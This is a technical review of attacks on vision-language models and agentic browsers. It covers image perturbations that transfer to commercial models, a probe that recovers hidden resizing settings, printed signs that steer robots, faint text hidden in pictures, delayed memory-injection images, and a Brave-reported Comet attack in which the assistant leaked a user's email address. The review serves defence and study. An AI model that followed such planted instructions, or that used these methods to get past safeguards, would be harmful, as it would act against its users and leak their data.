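In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photos and target pictures for each. It succeeded in 55.7% to 61.4% of cases on the three GPT-5.6 models, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates were somewhat higher on the earlier GPT-5.5 (69.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%) but slightly lower on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%), so newer versions have not been consistently harder to attack.

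The definition of success is generous. The target model describes both the altered photo and the target picture, another model scores the descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1, and any score of at least 0.5 counts as a success. In Jia and colleagues' test, the average score, including failed attempts, was 0.47 to 0.51 on the three GPT-5.6 models and 0.59 on Claude Opus 5. Even if every failed attempt on Opus 5 had scored zero, the successful ones would have averaged only about 0.78. An attacker can therefore often make a model describe roughly the intended subject, but not necessarily the details of the intended scene. That may be enough for a false product category, but it wouldn't be for a false dose on a medicine box.

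An attacker can make a model answer incorrectly without knowing the user's question. Nie and colleagues built images without using any questions, then asked six commercial models about the original photos. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, a drop that includes wrong answers the attacker didn't intend. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% at high effort.

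The same weakness affects models that screen images. Nie and colleagues perturbed pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes, then asked models whether the pictures were unsafe. The detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker can perturb an image this way in about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

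### Why image jailbreaks transferred so poorly

Two years earlier, transfer had looked far weaker in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). The researchers optimised images to make an open model answer a wide range of harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were built on, but across more than 40 open models they had little or no effect on any other, even when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once. Transfer was no better when the attacked model and the target shared a vision encoder or a language model.

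Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, the target started from the same components as the attacked model but received extra training data. The attack raised a judge model's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. When the target was the same model trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the attack raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. Images built on eight near-copies worked almost perfectly on most of the remaining ones, but not at all on one trained in two stages.

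The newer results are consistent with this because the attacks had different goals. To make a model identify a panda as a dog, a perturbation only has to shift the encoder's output. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images through the whole model to produce particular harmful answers, so the images could depend on details of the language model and of the network connecting it to the encoder. This dependence would also explain why a shared encoder didn't help.

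Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that multimodal models may resist transfer attacks better than image classifiers do, but they did not claim that such attacks don't exist. The 2026 results are strong evidence against that suggestion for misdescription. The negative result from Schaeffer and colleagues still holds for jailbreaks that use only perturbations, on the models they tested. An attacker who wants to give a closed model a command can instead write the words into the picture, or combine faint text with a perturbation, as Ding and colleagues did.

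### What an unknown resize does to a perturbation

Suppose a perturbation adds 8 to the brightness of one pixel and subtracts 8 from its neighbour. If the service halves the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, the two changes cancel. If the perturbation instead brightens a broad area and darkens the next one, averaging preserves most of it. Resizing also moves the picture relative to the patch grid, so a pattern the attacker computed for one patch may be split across two.

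Attackers who don't know the pipeline look for perturbations that survive many pipelines, usually by randomly cropping and altering the image during optimisation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also start with a coarse version of the target picture and add detail in stages, so the optimiser settles the broad shapes first. When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations, outlines of objects from the target scene became visible, while the perturbations from several earlier methods looked more like noise.

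Jia and colleagues varied brightness and colour balance during optimisation. In a smaller test of 100 pairs per model, removing this step lowered success on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%. The variation probably also helps the perturbations survive filters. JPEG compression lowered success from 85.5% to only 80.3%, while a median filter lowered it to 60.5% and DISCO, a neural network trained to remove perturbations, to 58.7%.

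The researchers first reduced every photo to 224×224 pixels, which under Anthropic's current rule takes 64 patches and needs no further reduction, so the results don't show how well the attack works after heavy shrinking. A picture on a web page may shrink once in the browser and again when the screenshot is resized. The published success rates therefore apply most directly to small uploads and are probably too high for large photos and screenshots.

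### Measuring a hidden pipeline from outside

Attackers can also find out the settings, as Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) did with ordinary queries in *Steal the Patch Size*. They showed models a 6×6 grid of randomly coloured squares and asked for the grid's size. A person can answer at a glance, but the models failed when the squares had particular widths.

The failures come from how the encoder divides the image into patches. Let each patch be $P$ pixels wide and each grid square $D$ pixels wide. If $D$ is a multiple of $P$, every patch lies inside one square and contains no edge. At other widths, many patches straddle two squares. Accuracy should therefore drop whenever $D$ is a multiple of $P$. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at multiples of 14 and GPT-4.1-mini's at multiples of 16. The probe also gave 16 for Qwen3-VL, an open model whose configuration anyone can check.

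To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, the researchers compared accuracy at multiples of each candidate width with accuracy everywhere else. They then shuffled the results many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap that large.

GPT-4o showed no regular drops, which suggested that the service resized every picture to one fixed size, $S \times S$. In that case each square of a 6×6 grid ends up $S/6$ pixels wide whatever its original width, so changing $D$ has no effect on how the squares line up with the patches. The researchers got around this by placing the grid in the top left corner of a larger blank canvas, $L$ pixels wide. The service then shrinks or enlarges everything by $S/L$, and a square that was $D$ pixels wide becomes $DS/L$. Accuracy drops when this is a multiple of $P$, so the drops are spaced

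$$T(L) = \frac{PL}{S}$$

pixels apart. With $L = 448$, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at widths of 28, 42, 56 and 70, which gives $T = 14$ and

$$\frac{S}{P} = \frac{L}{T} = \frac{448}{14} = 32.$$

If that ratio is right, canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels should give spacings of 15, 16 and 17, and they did.

The ratio alone doesn't settle the two values. A 448-pixel image with 14-pixel patches has a ratio of 32, and so does a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. Hu and colleagues separated the candidates with a consistency test. They asked GPT-4o about each image at its original size, then again after resizing it themselves to each candidate size. Resizing to the true $S$ should change the answer least, because the service then has no further resizing to do. In the comparison between 512 and 448, only the 512-pixel version matched the original answer for 320 images, and only the 448-pixel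 version did for 109. The other 771 images were ties. That gives

$$z = \frac{320 - 109}{\sqrt{320 + 109}} \approx 10.2,$$

far above the researchers' threshold of 3.1. The 512-pixel size beat the other two candidates by similar margins, so $S = 512$ and $P = 512/32 = 16$.

A sweep of about 40 square widths, with 200 images at each width, costs roughly $10 to $50. A model with a fixed input size needs one sweep for each canvas, plus the consistency test, but the total is still small for a serious attacker. The method also needs a stable pipeline. If a service crops according to content or resizes at random, the probe may give no clear result.

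### What the settings are worth

To see whether the settings help, Hu and colleagues built perturbations that should work on one model and fail on another. They reused the attack settings of an earlier study by Hu and other co-authors, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025). Leaving out the random variations, the new objective is

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{m} \Big[\ell_m\big(\pi_A(x+\delta)\big) - \alpha\, \ell_m\big(\pi_B(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

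Here $\pi_A$ is the preprocessing of the model under attack, and $\pi_B$ is the preprocessing of the model the attacker wants to leave unaffected. The loss $\ell_m$ is low when the attack works on surrogate $m$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to leaving the second model unaffected. The attack succeeds if a judge model classifies the attacked model's description as matching the attacker's chosen category and not the true one.

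| Pipeline the attack was built for | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing the pipeline therefore added a modest 8 percentage points on GPT-4o and 5 on Claude 3.7. The attack on GPT-4o already worked most of the time without this knowledge. Even with it, most attacks on Claude 3.7 failed, perhaps because Claude's encoder was less similar to the three surrogates. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of knowing the settings, because the optimiser had to avoid affecting a second model at the same time. An attacker without that constraint might gain more.

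Both models are now old, and the 18.5% isn't good evidence that Claude models resist transfer. Jia and colleagues reached 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues allowed pixel changes twice as large and judged success differently, but their result shows that a much higher rate is possible without knowing the pipeline.

An image that works against only some models may be more useful to an attacker than one that works against all of them. A company might screen images with one model and answer questions with another, and an image built for the second could pass the first model's screening. The screening system should therefore also check each image exactly as the production system will resize it.

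Much of this information is already public for current services. Anthropic and OpenAI publish patch widths of 28 and 32 pixels for their current models. These are double the 14 and 16 pixels that the probe found in older Claude and GPT models, as expected if the newer figures describe blocks of four smaller patches.

### An attacker who knows only a name

An attacker who puts plain text in a picture needs to know much less. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, studied attackers who put printed instructions where a robot's camera will see them. These attackers have no access to the model's weights, can't query the robot, and don't know what its user has asked. They know only the name it answers to, which was "Nova" in the experiments.

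The attackers prepare everything in advance on other models. A language model writes about 100 instructions addressed to the robot by name. The attackers paste each one onto an object, such as a paper bag, in pictures of likely surroundings, and keep the wording that an open model reads most accurately. They then use CLIP to find the part of the scene likely to get the most attention, and put the object there.

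The signs worked 80% of the time with Llama 3.2 90B and 92–98% of the time with the other five models in tests on a small vehicle with a camera, which had to navigate offices, corridors and a road. All six models are old; they include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1. The researchers also counted an attack as successful whenever the intended word appeared in the reply. If that word was "stop", an ordinary decision to stop, which the vehicle was allowed to make, would have counted too.

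With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the camera was one metre from the sign, 36% at five metres, and 12% when the camera viewed the sign at an angle of 60 degrees. Of the defences Ling and colleagues tried, masking all text in the camera image worked best, but it also hides street names and shop signs, which a navigation system needs. Masking only suspicious keywords let more attacks through.

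The assistant's name also mattered. In a small trial, all four models obeyed a sign addressed to Nova and ignored one addressed to Bob. When the sign named nobody, two obeyed it. Keeping an assistant's name private could therefore stop some attacks, but not one that addresses any AI reading the sign.

### Secrecy and randomness as defences

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections under this assumption, adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that use special prompting let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of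 attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

One of the 12, MELON, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. It runs an agent twice, first on the user's task and then with a request to summarise the content instead. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction hidden in the content. Attackers who knew nothing about this check still succeeded 76% of the time. Those who knew how it worked told the agent to behave normally when summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy thus stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

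These experiments used text, so the figures don't carry over directly to images. They probably make image defences look stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues note that optimising text is slow and unreliable, whereas standard algorithms that need little computation have been breaking defences against image perturbations for years.

Attackers can't learn random preprocessing once and reuse that knowledge, as they could with a secret setting. Hu and colleagues recommend it for hiding the patch size, and it should disrupt their grid probe. It helps much less against perturbations once attackers build similar random changes into their method, as in the strongest existing transfer attacks, and it doesn't remove text that stays legible at every size. Randomness can also interfere with ordinary use. If an agent clicks on a screenshot, for example, the service would have to convert positions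 in the randomly resized image back to screen positions each time.

### How many tries an attacker gets

A fair objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers may get far fewer attempts than researchers do. Anthropic gives the automated attacker in its browser test 100 attempts per environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. A provider that notices the failed attempts and suspends the account could keep an attacker's success rate near the lower figure.

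This works best for uploads, where one account makes all the attempts. It does little against an attacker who optimises the image on surrogate models, because that involves no queries to the target. On web pages, every visiting agent gives the attacker another try. The page's owner can show each visitor a different image, and the provider sees only unrelated customers opening a website. In a retrieval corpus, the attacker may get only one chance to place the image and no sign of whether it worked. But the image stays there, and each matching question gives it another chance to work.

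## Images that users upload

A user who uploads a malicious image may be the attacker or may be unknowingly passing on a stranger's image, and developers can't easily tell which. Attackers who upload the image themselves usually affect only their own conversation, but they can also spread it to thousands of users who may then upload it.

### Why a picture can weaken a refusal

Sansoterra and colleagues found that training a model to refuse written requests carries over only partly to requests in pictures. A hostile uploader can also split a request so that neither half looks harmful, by uploading a picture of an object and typing a question about how to make the object shown. A filter that reads only the text will not detect the harmful request.

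Pixels are also easier to optimise than words. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, points out that an attacker adjusting a written prompt is limited to tokens from a fixed list, whereas pixel values leave far more room for small changes. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) recommends adding visual jailbreaks to safety training. It also raises the open question of whether a single internal refusal signal serves both text and images.

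These explanations assume the picture contains something useful to the attacker. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested a case where it doesn't. They attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned an image, and compared the answers with those to the text alone. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones.

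Testing harmful requests alone can't distinguish a model that has become worse at recognising harm from one that has become more willing to answer everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the share of harmful requests refused, $H$, with the share of harmless requests refused, $F$, into a refusal threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. A higher $c$ means the model refuses less overall. For one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image raised $c$ from 0.25 to about 1.10 because refusals fell on both sets of requests.

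The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings. Ten became stricter and seven became looser. These six show the range:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only → blank image | Harmful requests refused, text only → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 63.5% → 67.0% | 90.1% → 92.5% |
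| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 43.6% → 20.2% | 93.9% → 69.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |

The direction of the change is hard to predict. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the Thinking version became looser by almost the same amount. The content of the image hardly mattered, since an ordinary photograph had about as large an effect as the blank one in most settings. Filler text with the same number of tokens did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare them.

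In most settings the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so a later image can't change how they encode the request, but it can still affect the decision to answer. When the researchers prevented everything after the image in MiMo-VL from drawing on it, refusals of harmful requests rose from 67.9% back to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the image's average effect on one internal state and added it to 100 harmless text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, about half the rise the image itself caused. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

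Zhang and colleagues say their results refute Li and colleagues, who concluded in *Do VLMs share safety neurons across modalities?* (2026) that refusal depends primarily on the text. That claim of refutation is slightly overstated, because with the blank image attached, models in every setting still refused a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. The text still strongly influenced which requests a model refused, even though the image changed how readily it refused requests in general.

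The study also doesn't show how much a hostile uploader gains. The researchers counted refusals without grading the answers, and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. They tested the models without the filters a commercial service may add. But anyone who measures an image jailbreak should run a blank image as a control, because some of the apparent success may come from attaching any picture at all.

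### Image jailbreaks on current models

Attackers can still jailbreak some current commercial models with images whose content they choose. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) compares a new attack with FigStep, an established attack that writes the forbidden request into an image. On GPT-5.6, the new attack succeeded on 34.5% of requests about economic harm, against 12.7% for FigStep, and on 59.8% of requests for financial advice, against 27.7%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded on 67.5% of the economic harm requests and 65.6% of the financial advice requests, roughly twice FigStep's rates. Financial advice is a mild kind of misuse, so these figures are weak evidence about requests for help with weapons.

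The same work reports a single image that still worked on an average of 22 out of 40 harmful requests when the attacker used it on another model, InternVL3.5-8B. Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no such transfer between older models. InternVL3.5-8B also answers some harmful requests when given a blank image, but this probably explains only a small part of the result. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it answered 10% to 23% of harmful requests with a blank image, depending on whether reasoning was on. Those tests used a different set of requests, so the comparison is rough.

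*PHANTOM* (2026), a large dataset of image attacks, shows how much success rates vary with the attack method. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, drawing the request as a flowchart succeeded 37% of the time, while splitting it into sub-questions and adding distracting pictures succeeded 66% of the time. Claude Opus models refused outright much more often than GPT or Gemini models but were about as robust overall as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ranking models by refusals alone would have been misleading.

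*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looks for jailbreaks reliable enough to reuse, which it defines as a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the image results on GPT-5.6, which are all below 75%. But a hostile uploader who can retry doesn't need a reliable method. If attempts were independent, three tries with a 34.5% success rate each would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, so retrying probably helps less than this.

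### Faint text in a stranger's picture

An attacker who plants an instruction in an image for other people to upload must hide it from them and still get the model to follow it. Nagaraja and colleagues used software to find a large, even area of a photograph, such as a pavement, and wrote the instruction there in the area's average colour, brightened by 20 levels on the 255-point scale. GPT-4-turbo followed the instruction in 64% of cases when the text also told it to ignore the objects in the photo, and in 41% without that addition.

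Better camouflage made the attack less successful. The success rate was at most 25% when each letter was matched to the background directly behind it, and at most 10% when each pixel was blended separately. Bright purple text in the middle of the picture succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording.

The 64% figure is probably too high for real uploads. The researchers sent each image without a question, so the model had no user request to follow instead of the hidden instruction. The model also only had to print a fixed string. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed the text in the images.

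Zhu included a question. The open model LLaVA-NeXT-72B had to name the breed of a dog or cat in each of 500 photographs, choosing from four answers, while faint text told it to give a particular wrong one. Zhu compared this with perturbations built on a smaller model that used the same vision encoder:

| Largest change to any colour value | Wrong answer chosen by the attacker, faint text | Wrong answer chosen by the attacker, best perturbation |
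|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 out of 255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 out of 255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Text was therefore the better choice for an attacker with few resources, although the perturbations came from a single surrogate model and newer methods transfer much better. In a preliminary test, open models with up to 32 billion parameters could read an instruction in a picture but didn't follow it, whereas the 72-billion-parameter model did. Better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack this way unless its developer also trains it to ignore instructions from strangers.

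### Perturbations that plant an answer

A perturbation adds no words to the image that the user could find, but making a model give one particular answer is much harder than disrupting its answers. Liu and Lao attacked four open models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, allowing changes of up to 16 out of 255. For each target phrase, they optimised an abstract-looking image, then used a ready-made network to turn it into noise that they could add to ordinary pictures.

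BLIP-2, one of the four models, never changed its answer and accounts for a third of the 6,615 comparisons. On the other three models, the noise changed more than 99% of the answers, but only 1.1% contained any trace of the planted content. In the attack's clearest success, a model given a screenshot of Python code described a web browser and printed the attacker's web address. When Liu and Lao tried this image on GPT-4o, it detected the distortion and read the code correctly.

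Liu and Lao's counts only weakly support their conclusion that planted content appears mostly in screenshots and documents, where an address or account number would fit. Some trace of it appeared in 0.77% of comparisons for the four screenshots and documents and in 0.74% for the three photographs. Clearer cases were more common in documents, but there were few of them.

The low rate may also reflect Liu and Lao's method. They suspect the network that generates the noise loses the exact phrase. Attacks that optimise the final image directly have done better.

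One of these is CrossMPI (2026), which alters only the image but tries to change the task the model performs. A user might ask what colour a car is, and the model would answer as if asked about an animal. The attacker puts the altered picture and the user's question through an open model, does the same with a target picture and the attacker's question, and adjusts the altered picture's pixels until both pairs produce similar internal states.

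With pixel changes limited to 16 out of 255, CrossMPI succeeded in an average of 66.4% of cases across six open models and three sets of images. The rate was about 75% on five older models, several of which closely resemble the surrogate models used to build the attack, but only 21% on Qwen2.5-VL. The average includes only results from the surrogate that worked best on each target. The attacker also knew the user's exact question, which a stranger who posts a picture online would not know.

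Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, found a way around that last problem. An image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, so the attack can stay inactive until the user raises a topic the attacker chose. Someone could upload a photo of a landmark, ask where it is, plan a holiday, and much later ask which stock to buy. The model answers normally until the last question, then recommends the stock the attacker chose.

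To build the image, the attacker optimises for two answers at once:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y_b \mid c^{(k)} \oplus t_b, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{with}\quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le 8/255$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. The first term rewards a normal answer $y_a$ to an ordinary opening question $t_a$. The second rewards the planted answer $y_b$ to the trigger question $t_b$ after a conversation $c^{(k)}$. The attacker varies the length of that conversation, up to eight turns, so that the attack doesn't depend on when the trigger question comes.

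Schlarmann and Hein tested three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, in conversations of up to 27 turns. The planted answers recommended a stock, a phone, a car that doesn't exist and a political party. An attack counted as successful only if the planted answer appeared at the trigger and no related keyword appeared earlier. The attack succeeded in some conversations for every combination of model and planted answer, including in conversations unlike the ones used to build the image. Rewording the questions lowered the success rate slightly. An earlier method that optimised for a single question failed almost completely after the first turn.

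An attacker can make many pictures, test them and post only the ones that work, so a high average success rate isn't necessary. But the attacker needs the weights of the target model or of the model it was fine-tuned from. Images built on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other teams had fine-tuned from it. A company that fine-tunes a public model therefore gets little protection from keeping its own weights secret. Schlarmann and Hein did not demonstrate the attack on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Their pictures were 224×224 pixels, so the results don't show whether the perturbation would survive when a large photo is shrunk.

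### When an upload reaches other people

In several common products, an upload can affect more than one session, contrary to the usual assumption. In a customer-support queue, for example, a hostile user might attach a photo of a damaged parcel, and an agent that can issue refunds reads it in a session that belongs to the company. This attacker chooses the image and the message, sees the outcome and can open another ticket. The agent should therefore treat the customer's photo as untrusted, even though it arrived through an upload form.

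Software that processes invoices and job applications has a similar problem. If it puts several files into one context to save money, an instruction in one applicant's scan can affect how the model assesses the others. Giving each file its own context prevents this, although the model can still misjudge the file that contains the instruction.

In a shared workspace, one employee may upload a supplier's brochure and another may ask about it weeks later. The second employee may assume that a colleague checked it. The workspace should record where each image came from and keep that information attached when someone reuses the image.

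Saved memory can extend an attack beyond the conversation. Starting a new chat normally removes the image and its perturbation from the context, unless the assistant saved the image and loads it again later. Saving only a written summary would discard the perturbation, but the summary could still include a false statement the model had already made. An assistant should therefore ask the user before it saves a preference or fact it took from an image.

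### Controls on uploads

The simplest control is to accept only a few still-image formats and limit the dimensions. The software should identify the format from the file's contents instead of its name, and reject excessive dimensions before decoding, because a small compressed file can expand into enough pixels to exhaust a server's memory. Refusing animations ensures that a filter doesn't inspect one frame while the model receives another. Limiting dimensions also restricts the scaling ratio that hidden-text attacks depend on, as Quiring and colleagues' formula shows. These controls don't stop tampered pictures that are small and valid, like those in Schlarmann and Hein's tests.

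Decoding needs its own protection. In 2016, flaws in ImageMagick, a widely used image library, let a crafted file run commands on the server that processed it. Decoders should run in an isolated process without passwords or network access. The service can then write a new file from the decoded pixels, which removes metadata and fixes how transparent areas look. These steps protect the server well but don't remove instructions visible in the pixels.

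Re-encoding as a JPEG can also weaken perturbations. On one set of photographs, it cut CrossMPI's success rate from 90.2% to 5.9% on one version of MiniGPT-4 and from 96.1% to 8.8% on BLIP-2. Random resizing and padding instead cut the rate to 4.9% on MiniGPT-4 and 24.5% on BLIP-2. Combining the model's answers to several randomly masked copies worked best, with at most 1% of attacks succeeding on the same photographs, but it requires several model calls per upload. The attackers hadn't prepared for JPEG compression, and earlier experiments with other attacks show that preparing for it can restore much of the success rate. Zhu expects noise removal to leave the outlines of faint text intact but did not test this.

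Showing users the exact image that the model receives would have exposed the hidden instruction in the Gemini CLI attack, if the user looked. The service has to create the preview after all resizing and should send that same file to the model. Trail of Bits didn't measure how many users would notice the text. A preview can't reveal a perturbation too faint to see, and it doesn't help when the uploader is the attacker or when nobody is watching the queue.

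Rate limits mainly target hostile uploaders. They make repeated jailbreak attempts slower and easier to notice, and they could interrupt a probe for hidden preprocessing settings, which needs thousands of images. Limits work better if the service also groups near-identical images across accounts, since an attacker can open several. They can't stop an attack that works on the first attempt, including one perfected on an open model. Zhang and colleagues sent each request only once with the blank image and still saw large drops in refusals.

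A model that treats text in an uploaded image as content needs two separate rules, because the uploader may be the attacker or the victim. When deciding whether to refuse, the model should consider the typed text and the text in the image together, so that moving part of a request into an image does not help the user avoid a refusal. When deciding whether to act on instructions in the image, it should follow the rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* and give them no authority beyond what the user's typed message grants.

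Sansoterra and colleagues' training results support the first rule, but their experiments didn't test the second rule with a stranger's image. Neither rule helps against images that contain no instruction, such as an edited photograph of a medicine box or an image with a perturbation that plants a stock tip.

Services could also remove an image from the context once the conversation has moved on. That should stop a delayed attack like Schlarmann and Hein's if the trigger question comes after the removal, although they did not test this defense. The user would have to attach the image again to ask another question about it, and the model might still repeat anything false it had already written.

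## Images an agent meets on web pages

An agent that browses the web sees many pictures its user never chose. When a user asks it to find a cheap flight, it also sees adverts, hotel photos, profile pictures and pop-ups that strangers put on the pages it visits.

### How a page becomes an image

A browser assembles a page from parts that come from many servers. It downloads the page's code, then the pictures and scripts that code refers to, and often several frames, which are small pages inside the larger one. An advert usually sits in a frame from an advertising company's server. The browser draws all these parts as one grid of pixels. A screenshot copies that grid, so the model receives the advert and the site's own "Buy" button in the same picture, with nothing to mark who supplied which part.

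Many agents read the page's code as well. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe how a research agent called SeeAct combines the two inputs. It chooses each action in two stages:

$$y_n = \pi_1(q, H_n, x_n), \qquad a_{n+1} = \pi_2(q, H_n, x_n, y_n, e_n)$$

Here $q$ is the user's task, $H_n$ is the list of actions so far and $x_n$ is the screenshot. The first stage, $\pi_1$, writes a plan $y_n$ in words, such as "click the Add to Cart button". The second stage, $\pi_2$, also receives the page's code $e_n$ and turns the plan into a click, $a_{n+1}$. Since the plan depends on the screenshot and not on the code, someone who changes what the screenshot shows can change the plan, and the second stage will look for whatever button the new plan names.

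An image can also reach the model without the page around it. An agent may fetch the image file from its URL, so the model receives it at its original size instead of the size shown on the page. Or a user may take a screenshot of part of a page and ask the assistant about it.

### Who can place a picture there

Site owners control the whole page, but other people can add content to it. Advertisers buy space on it, merchants upload product photos, and visitors post comments and profile pictures. They can do this without hacking the site, although they can't change its buttons or code.

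In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker can get with this kind of ordinary access. Their tool runs an agent on a harmless task in simulated web applications and records which parts of each page the agent relies on. It then writes an instruction into the most promising part, such as a comment or a message, and rewrites it after each failure. The tool found 44 attacks on four applications, including three that started in one application and did their damage in another. The attacker has to watch the traffic between a copy of the agent and its model while preparing the attack, but needs only a normal account to plant it. The instructions were written text, so the results show how much an attacker can reach from an ordinary account but provide little evidence about how well images work.

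An uploaded image normally reaches one conversation. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single payload on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to target particular users or systems. An advert can spread further because the same file may appear on many sites. A hostile site owner can also send the tampered image only to visitors that look like AI agents and a clean one to everyone else, including anyone who investigates a complaint.

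### Faint text in the Comet browser

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker puts a picture on a web page, with an instruction in faint light blue letters on a yellow background. A person sees a yellow wall.
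2. The user takes a screenshot with Comet's own tool and asks an ordinary question about it.
3. Comet extracts the text, including the faint letters, and passes it to the model with nothing to separate it from the user's question.
4. The model follows the instruction with the browser's tools.

In the demonstration, the assistant looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page. It then opened a URL chosen by the attacker with the email address attached, so whoever runs the server at that URL could read it. The assistant acted with the logged-in user's privileges, so it could read the email address from the account page, which the attacker's own page could not have done.

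Chaikin and Sahib suspect that a separate text-recognition program extracted the letters, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. This matters for defence because the browser can check text extracted by a separate program, or label it as untrusted, before the model sees it. If the model reads the pixels directly, there is no text to check at that point.

Brave's post gives no success rate, so it shows only that the attack was possible in a real product. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Willison pointed out in a blog note, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that the post left it unclear whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

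The Comet user had to take a screenshot and ask about it, so this attack falls between an upload and a page visit. In Brave's second example, the user only had to tell the Fellou browser to go to a page. The browser sent the page's visible text to its model, which followed instructions in that text, opened the user's Gmail and leaked the title of a recent email. That attack used ordinary page text, but an image could deliver instructions the same way to an agent that takes its own screenshots, since the attacker only has to wait for the agent to visit the page.

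### One screenshot, several sites

Browsers normally keep sites apart with the same-origin policy. Code from one site can't read or change content from another, even when one is framed inside the other, so an advert in a frame can't read the bank page around it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes a range of attacks on agentic browsers to the loss of this separation, including planting false information and leaking data between sites.

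In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built test pages with embedded frames and asked each browser's assistant what it could see and do. In the last test, they asked it to follow the page's instructions.

| Browser assistant | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Types into a page when the page asks |
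|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, normal mode | No | After permission to switch mode | After permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Screenshots seem to account for part of the first column. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read only the visible part of a frame from another site, which suggests that they read it from a screenshot. The same-origin policy limits what code can read, so it doesn't prevent an agent from reading both sites in a screenshot that contains them.

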